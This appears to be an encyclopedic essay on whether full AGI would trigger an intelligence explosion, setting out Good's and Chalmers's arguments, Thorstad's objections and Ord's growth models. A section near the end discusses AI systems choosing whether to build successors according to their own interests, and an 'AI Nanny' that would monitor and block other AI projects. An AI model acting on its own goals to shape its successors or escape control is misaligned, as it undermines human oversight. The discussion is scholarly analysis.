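# Whether full AGI would lead to a singularity, and whether what comes after it can be forecast

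## What "full AGI" and "singularity" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than one job well. The technological singularity is a hypothetical event that would follow from AGI. Machines would take over designing machines, each generation would be better at it than the last, and AI would soon far surpass any human mind. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularized it.

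Researchers disagree sharply about the singularity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. Part of the disagreement arises because different authors use the same terms to mean different things.

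### Full AGI and superintelligence

Full AGI is an AI system, or a set of systems, able to do all the intellectual work humans can do, including AI research. Most published definitions of AGI require less, or something different. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The work left out by "most" might include the parts of AI research that delay all the rest. The foundation ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet this standard for learning before it had learned to do any particular job.

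Because several definitions of AGI are in circulation, a model's developer and its outside evaluators can disagree about whether it qualifies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The ARC Prize foundation, which tested the model, declined to make that claim in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

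A system that automates AI research and little else also falls short of full AGI, but it may well come sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and a strong commercial motive to automate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. The models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly separate a "narrow" capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from a "broad" one, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability feeds back into AI progress. AI could therefore surpass people at improving algorithms and still lag in other practical work, for instance because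 it lacks data. A rapid rise in capability could also begin before full AGI exists, and systems would then reach full AGI during that rise.

The definition of full AGI sets no limit on what it costs to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power a single leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, but only if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. If the first full AGI cost as much per hour as the people it could replace, it would add little to the research workforce. A company or government may also keep people in the work for legal reasons, or out of caution or habit, even if AI could do it.

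Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. There is no agreed technical threshold for it, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, but Thorstad collects some that proponents have offered. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is hard to say what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would be, and the gap between a human and a mouse is also hard to measure. Full AGI may also be closer to superintelligence than the two names suggest. AI systems improve unevenly, and a system counts as full AGI only when its weakest skill reaches the human level. By then, it will probably be far better than humans at many other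 things.

### Recursive self-improvement and its possible results

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Chan and colleagues divide it into two steps. First, AI systems that can do research make the research workforce larger, faster and more skilled. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This loop is fastest in software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

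Older technologies had loops of this kind too. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues complain that the term "recursive self-improvement" is slippery. Some definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity, while others cover only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a broad use. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he applies the term whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode, multiply the speed of progress or fizzle out. This use helpfully separates the process from its result. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build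 them. How far it will go is an open question, and the possible results differ greatly in strength.

The weakest is a one-off speed-up, in which AI research becomes some number of times faster and then settles at the new pace or slips back. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power of a training run, and that AI can improve only one of them. However good the AI becomes, the run will still need at least half its original computing power. The speed-up is also limited when there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them, since AI will very likely help more with some parts of its own development than with others.

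Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee it, because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may outpace the gains from better AI. The acceleration may also be gentle. If the pace of progress rose by 5 per cent a year, it would take about fourteen years to double. The acceleration may also end once some input that AI cannot supply runs short.

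In an intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement carries AI capability far past the human level in a short time. Authors tend to specify either the speed or the level of capability reached, but not both. Chan and colleagues specify the speed, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Thorstad emphasizes the level, with growth that continues until artificial agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Five years of progress in five months would fit Chan and colleagues' description even if AI then levelled off a little above the best humans, but it would not fit Thorstad's description or refute his thesis.

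Superintelligence could also arrive gradually. By Thorstad's arithmetic, an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The result would be a superintelligence, but few people would call that growth an explosion. The outcomes also don't form a strict sequence. A one-off twentyfold speed-up that lasted six months would produce ten years of progress, which might count as an explosion even without further acceleration.

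A finite-time singularity is a property of a mathematical model in which a quantity goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality; those who use such models typically believe that the model will stop matching the world before that date. Thorstad gives an example from 1960, when von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Such a model can still describe a long period of growth before it fails, and Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. An intelligence explosion therefore does not need a finite-time singularity, although Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Doubts about an explosion in their sense have little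 bearing on whether AI might quickly pass the human level and stop far above it.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Outside mathematics, people use "singularity" even more loosely. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, sorted its uses into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

For Good and Yudkowsky, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this view, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before reaching physical limits.

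Vinge's singularity is an "event horizon", a limit to prediction that arises because minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from the present. The strong version is that nobody can foresee anything about that future, just as nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. Yudkowsky considers Vinge's meaning the original one, since Vinge coined the word.

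In Kurzweil's sense, the singularity is steadily accelerating change. On this view, technological change speeds up further change, so people who judge the future by what they have seen in their own lifetimes expect too little of it. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

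Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, some forecasters extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. They assume that the new minds would not change the pace of progress, which contradicts Good's school, and that humans can predict what happens after those minds arrive, which contradicts Vinge's. People still mix the meanings. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the Singularity of Vinge's novels as an explosion of the type Good envisioned, then turns to today's debate about AI research. Thorstad adds another element, a break in history after which humanity's future depends mostly on its dealings with AI systems. This element concerns power more than prediction, since people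 might foresee such a break quite clearly.

An explosion and a limit to prediction can each occur without the other. If AI capability shot up within a year, people could still reasonably forecast some things about the following year. Chan and colleagues offer one such forecast: AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must still manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. People can foresee this difference without being as capable as a superintelligence. A slow transition, meanwhile, could still lead somewhere nobody had imagined. An observer in 1780 who correctly expected steam power to spread over a century would have had little basis for describing the cities and political parties at the end of it. A slow transition does let people revise their forecasts along the way, which helps those living through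 the change more than those trying to predict the outcome from the start.

### The two questions

These distinctions raise two questions. The first is how probable an intelligence explosion is, given that full AGI exists. This probability depends on the date of AGI only through the conditions at the time, such as the amount of computing power available. Someone who expects full AGI next year may still think an explosion unlikely. Muehlhauser (2012) also separated the two issues, making one claim about the chance of human-level AI before 2100 and another about what would happen if someone created it. A government or company might halt the process, so the probability of an explosion is lower than it would be if nobody intervened.

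The second question is whether anyone can be justified in calling any particular outcome after full AGI probable, when nobody has observed a world like that. A lucky guess does not count, because the forecaster must have good grounds for it. The question applies to modest forecasts as well as dramatic ones, and it arises with or without an explosion, because full AGI alone would be unprecedented.

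Yudkowsky's schools show that the two questions can have different answers. Someone who combines Good's view with Vinge's will expect an intelligence explosion to take AI far above us, but will think we cannot predict the results. Someone who holds the strong form of Kurzweil's view can reject the explosion and still make forecasts. On that view, progress follows a smooth curve with no sudden break at the human level, and the curve justifies dated predictions about what comes after that level.

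No one has observed full AGI as defined here, so all the evidence is indirect. The evidence on the explosion consists of philosophical arguments, mathematical models of growth, measurements of how much progress past research effort has produced, experiments and company records of AI doing AI research, and comparisons with earlier upheavals. The evidence on the world afterwards consists of arguments about the limits of prediction and about probability itself, along with the track record of long-range forecasts. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence for an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. AI companies hold much of the data that could improve it, and they report it unevenly.

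## Philosophical arguments from AGI to an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he thought an explosion would unquestionably follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage and supplies the steps that Good left out. In full, the argument runs as follows:

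1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design.
3. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and to every machine after it.
5. Each machine does what it is capable of doing.
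6. Therefore machine intelligence will rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

### Good's missing premise

Good's argument starts from a system more capable than full AGI. A system that only matches people at design does not meet his definition, so something else has to carry it past the human level. "Better at designing" is also ambiguous. An engineer who designs the same bridge in half the time is better than her colleagues in one sense, but her bridge is no stronger. His argument requires machines whose best designs are better than people's, not just machines that design faster.

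The more serious gap comes just before the conclusion. An endless sequence of improving machines does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose that the first machine exceeds the best human by one unit of intelligence, and that each later machine adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 1.5 units after two machines, 1.75 after three and about 1.998 after ten, and it never reaches 2. Good therefore needs a further premise, that each machine gains enough design ability to keep the later gains from shrinking too quickly. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they still shrink but their total has no ceiling, although it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10.

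In a "speed explosion", the time between generations halves with each generation. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it briefly in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical laws rule out the infinite version, but a shorter run of doublings could still be very fast. If each generation also adds half as much as the last, the total gain still stops at 2 units, though it gets there sooner.

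Self-improvement in ordinary software can stall. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster on the first pass and 3 per cent faster on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. The faster program still uses the same tricks as the original, so it is no better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that become better at improving themselves, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

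A parody of Good's argument shows why it needs the missing premise. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recalls a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley who replaced Good's machine with a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teaching can achieve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

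### From human level to superintelligence in steps

Chalmers restated Good's argument as three premises, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must deny at least one of them. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Full AGI would settle the first premise, so only the other two matter here.

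In this argument, "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could come true far too slowly for most people to call it an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be significant, since human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that 300 years at this rate would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

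The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people could design a system more intelligent than themselves only if they completely understood their own minds. Chalmers answered that designers do not need that understanding, because machine learning can take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

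This step could still fail if human intelligence were at or near the highest possible level, or if people could create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. It could also fail if human intelligence were a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse, but he replies that designers can also make large jumps to quite different kinds of mind. The step requires only a small improvement, and full AGI will probably surpass us at many things from the start.

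The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers writes δ for the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. He then defines a sequence of machines in which each is built by the previous one and is more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every machine builds another, the sequence never ends, and since each step adds at least δ, the machines' intelligence must eventually reach the level of AI++.

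The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether each machine could produce another that is at least δ better. Chalmers thinks so because of the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent can build a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the steps do not shrink. With steps of 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which would be about four years at one generation a month or half a century at one a year. The proportionality thesis does not determine how long each generation takes. For speed, Chalmers relies on a separate assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than our brains.

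The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series of gains will converge and intelligence will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definition excludes this case because it requires every step to be at least δ. That is correct, but the definition doesn't show that such machines are possible. If the gains shrink below δ, the sequence he defined ends, and the objection then applies to the proportionality thesis instead. Chalmers agrees that this thesis is the key issue and that he has no knockdown argument for the possibility of AI++. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on the thesis.

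However, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The objection that nothing grows without limit therefore does not refute his argument, because a process that stopped after 49 generations would be enough.

It is also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 110 does not mean that someone is 10 per cent more intelligent than a person who scores 100. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of it, such as a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitions, but our intuitions are a poor guide to minds far more intelligent than ours.

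Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. If increasing some ability, such as programming, proportionately increases the ability to create systems that have it, that ability would explode. Other abilities would rise with it only if it correlates with them or with the ability to create systems that have them. He finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An explosion in programming might therefore barely change the ability to make peace or win wars. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capability raises the same issue.

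Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, shortages of resources, and decisions by people or machines not to continue. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, since that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Even so, if a shortage of energy or computing power halted the process after three generations, his conclusion would still be true, but there would be no explosion. Any estimate of how likely an explosion is therefore has to consider how likely the defeaters are.

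### Objections to rapid growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He first argues that claims of such rapid growth start with a low probability and need correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

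How low they should start depends on the comparison. A thousandfold gain in 18 months looks absurd compared with ordinary technologies, but no ordinary technology could take over the research that improved it. A commenter on Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper asked what evidence, short of an explosion beginning, would convince Thorstad. Thorstad does say that a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially would help his opponents. The low starting point is reasonable for Bostrom's figures but harder to justify for more modest claims, such as several years of progress in one year.

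Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He says AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not from who is working on it. The record of drug and chip research supports him, at least for human researchers.

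But another commenter on the forum cited work by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in which growth accelerates despite strongly diminishing returns because economic output can pay for more AI workers, who then produce more output. Whether this happens depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. A defender of Thorstad's paper replied that it never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one reason for doubt that a strong opposing argument could overcome.

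Bottlenecks are a separate problem, since a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work of improving AI took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. If the nine-tenths became ten times faster instead, the whole process would be about 5.3 times faster. Thorstad adds that better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and that nobody can plausibly make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

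Critics of the bottleneck argument answer that one input can often replace another. Developers who run short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. Data is easier to replace than factories, so bottlenecks seem most likely to hold back an explosion that depends on new hardware. They are also a stronger objection to extreme claims than to moderate ones, for which a tenfold speed-up could be enough.

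A fourth objection concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that human minds are near the limit. He also expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, though he offers no calculation. His answer is fairly convincing about how high intelligence could go, but it is a weaker response to Thorstad's point about speed, that finding ways around physical obstacles takes time even when the limit is far away.

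Thorstad's fifth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

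Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't support his opponents, because nobody has shown that odds at chess, or any other available scale, track the ability to design better AI.

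Thorstad's strongest objections are to the proportionality thesis itself. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who designed a computer from people who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it shows little about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between him and an average person was small.

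One reply in the forum discussion is that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, much greater intelligence may be possible, and a machine slightly better than we are might find improvements that we cannot. But this does not show how large each improvement would be. The comparison with Turing at most illustrates how the proportionality thesis could be true at one point, and does not establish that it holds over the long run, as the argument requires.

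Bostrom instead models the growth rate of intelligence as the design effort applied ("optimization power") divided by the effort needed for each further gain ("recalcitrance"). If an AI's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Faster growth requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To motivate this, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, broadly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad objects that sustaining Moore's law took an enormous increase in research effort, so recalcitrance had been rising. He thinks Bostrom's other suggestions, such as training AI on larger bodies of text, could plausibly improve AI but are not evidence of an explosion.

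That correction is sound for chips, but it does not settle the case of software, where a developer can use an improvement at once. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite evidence on progress in machine learning to argue that strong growth is plausible for software. This makes the dispute partly empirical, so philosophical argument alone cannot decide it.

They also question how much the extreme version matters. They separate a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and hold that the weak one has better arguments behind it, faces less compelling objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rejects the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

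This middle position fits the objections well, because scarcer ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits are most serious for growth that has to continue through many orders of magnitude. A burst that took AI from the level of a competent researcher to somewhat above the best ones would not have to last nearly as long. Thorstad could accept such a burst, but he would warn against carrying over conclusions from the stronger version. Slower growth gives rivals time to compete and people time to react, and it is harder to show that a less powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

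### Whether only speed is left to gain

Another argument against an intelligence explosion is that human intelligence is already universal. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. In the same way, human minds might be able to understand anything that any mind can understand. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) defines universality as a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and asks whether such a level exists and whether humans have reached it.

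There are reasons to doubt that an AGI could improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and human learning may also have a limit that we cannot see. Early AI programs that tried to extend their own abilities, such as Eurisko in the early 1980s, stopped making progress, and researchers came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". A more theoretical worry is that any efficient learner has to favour some kinds of answer over others, and the more strongly it does so, the narrower the range of things it can learn.

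Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing counterexample. Individual scientists forget, become set in their ways and die, but science as a whole has no obvious limit to what it can learn. It has reached counterintuitive ideas, such as that we live on a planet spinning through space. Hall suspects that the average individual may fall just short of universality while the community achieves it. If so, a large enough community of machines, each as capable as a human, could achieve it too.

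This conclusion supports one part of the case for an explosion and weakens another. If universality is possible, self-improvement need not stop at a fixed limit. But if humans already have it, future machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively", in Hall's words. They will be faster and have more memory, but we could in principle learn whatever they learn.

A difference in speed alone could be enormous. Hall imagined a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person, which he expected ten years of Moore's law to make possible. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in about two weeks. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. We would struggle to treat such a being as our equal, whatever we might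 understand in principle. He concludes that gains in speed and numbers alone could lead to something close to superintelligence.

Speed and numbers have limits, though. Experiments still take time, and a thousand copies of one researcher may not be worth a thousand different researchers. Kirk-Giannini defends the value of copies with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less able people. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Hall's argument partly supports the critic, since he thinks mavericks who oppose the prevailing view help keep science from getting stuck. He also expected any takeoff to be slower than many imagined, because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community. Full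 AGI would by definition reach that level, but it would not necessarily form a community.

The claim that humans are already universal is open to question. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that superintelligence was out of reach because ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that, if humans are no more than ordinary computers, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class. Intelligence can evidently vary a great deal within that class. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan argues that human thought is limited by a built-in commitment to dividing the world into subject and object, which an AI without our biological heritage could overcome. There is no obvious way to test this. Universality in principle also allows large differences in practice, because a person cannot use a proof that would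 take them a million years to follow.

### Whether anyone would build the next machine

An AI that can build a better successor may not do so. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. Developers might design AI+ systems to be averse to creating successors, or the systems might be intelligent enough to realize that successors are not in their interests. A more capable successor with different goals could displace its creator.

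An AI might not avoid this risk by modifying itself instead of building a successor, because the distinction between the two is not clear-cut. Yampolskiy observes that a system undergoing recursive self-improvement could replace most of its code from one generation to the next, which makes it unclear what "self" is being improved. An AI that worried about whether a successor would share its goals would have much the same reason to worry about thoroughly rewriting itself.

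Someone who expects an explosion can answer that a single AI+ would be enough if it strongly valued creating greater AI. Chalmers accepts that this may be correct if such a system comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to control it and block the path to superintelligence. An AI might also have no goals of its own and only carry out the research that people assign to it. The company or government in charge would then decide whether to create greater AI.

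Governments could try to stop the process by legal, financial or military means. When Chalmers discussed the issue with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. The discussion was informal, but the same reasoning would apply to any country that fears a rival.

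Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would monitor and block further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers doubts it would arrive in time, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist first. Only enormous worldwide coordination might prevent this, and a single breakaway project could defeat the plan. His objection assumes that competing projects continue while the nanny is being built. If governments could halt them for that long, they would already have much of the control the nanny was meant to provide.

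### Possibility without a probability

These arguments identify six conditions for an intelligence explosion, but none shows that one is impossible. The method that produced full AGI must extend beyond the human level, and the gains must hold up for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Skill at designing AI must bring other important abilities with it. Computing power and other inputs must keep pace, each generation must be short, and someone must keep the process going. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, all six would be met about 26 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure would be about 74 per cent. Philosophical argument gives no reason to prefer 80 per cent to 95 per cent, or the reverse. The conditions are also not independent, since better algorithms would reduce the need for computing power.

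## Growth models of self-improvement

Good's argument fails if each machine improves on the last by less and less. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which new technology helps people invent more but the remaining ideas become harder to find. Their growth models reduce the balance between these two effects to a few numbers that researchers can try to measure.

### The Jones equation with AI labour

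Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 52 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate a given staff can achieve falls by about 29 per cent each time technology doubles.

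With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. If technology first doubles in 4 months and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 25 years. Steady exponential growth requires a research workforce that also grows exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had made this possible in the past by allowing the population to rise.

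AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research labour it provides per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The labour force is then C × A. Ord puts this in place of L, a step that Solomonoff had taken in 1985, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β) if computing power stays fixed. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as AI improves, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. For growth to accelerate, the additional labour from more efficient AI must therefore outweigh the increasing difficulty of the research, which is a precise version of the premise missing from Good's argument.

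Suppose again that the first doubling takes 4 months, λ is 0.6 and computing power is fixed. The table below shows how long AI would take to improve by different amounts.

| β | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) | Billionfold gain (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 months | 30 months | 45 months | 52 months |
| 0.6 | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months | 120 months |
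| 0.7 | 4.3 months | 56 months | 167 months | 390 months |

With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 60 months. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and efficiency never becomes infinite. The model therefore has a finite-time singularity only when β is below a threshold between these two values. But a thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long at 0.7 as at 0.5, so someone who wants to know whether AI could improve dramatically within a few years does not need to know which side of the threshold β is on. The difference is much larger for a billionfold gain, which takes a little over four years at 0.5 and more than 32 at 0.7.

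This model describes growth in efficiency, not intelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself smarter, but he notes that the model does not cover an actual intelligence explosion.

The equation also treats many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This objection has less force for full AGI, since every copy could do the work of the best human researchers. But the equation still leaves out whatever a smarter successor could do that no number of copies could.

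### Explosions without a singularity

In the Jones equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation raises A to a constant power. Suppose instead that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. The logarithm of A then doubles at regular intervals. If A rises from 10 to 100 in one interval, it will reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

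Such cases are rare in equations like this one, where every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds will fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by then. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and Ord regards this as the default.

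His theorem gives two conditions for a finite-time singularity, and both are necessary:

1. Generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to an unlimited total.

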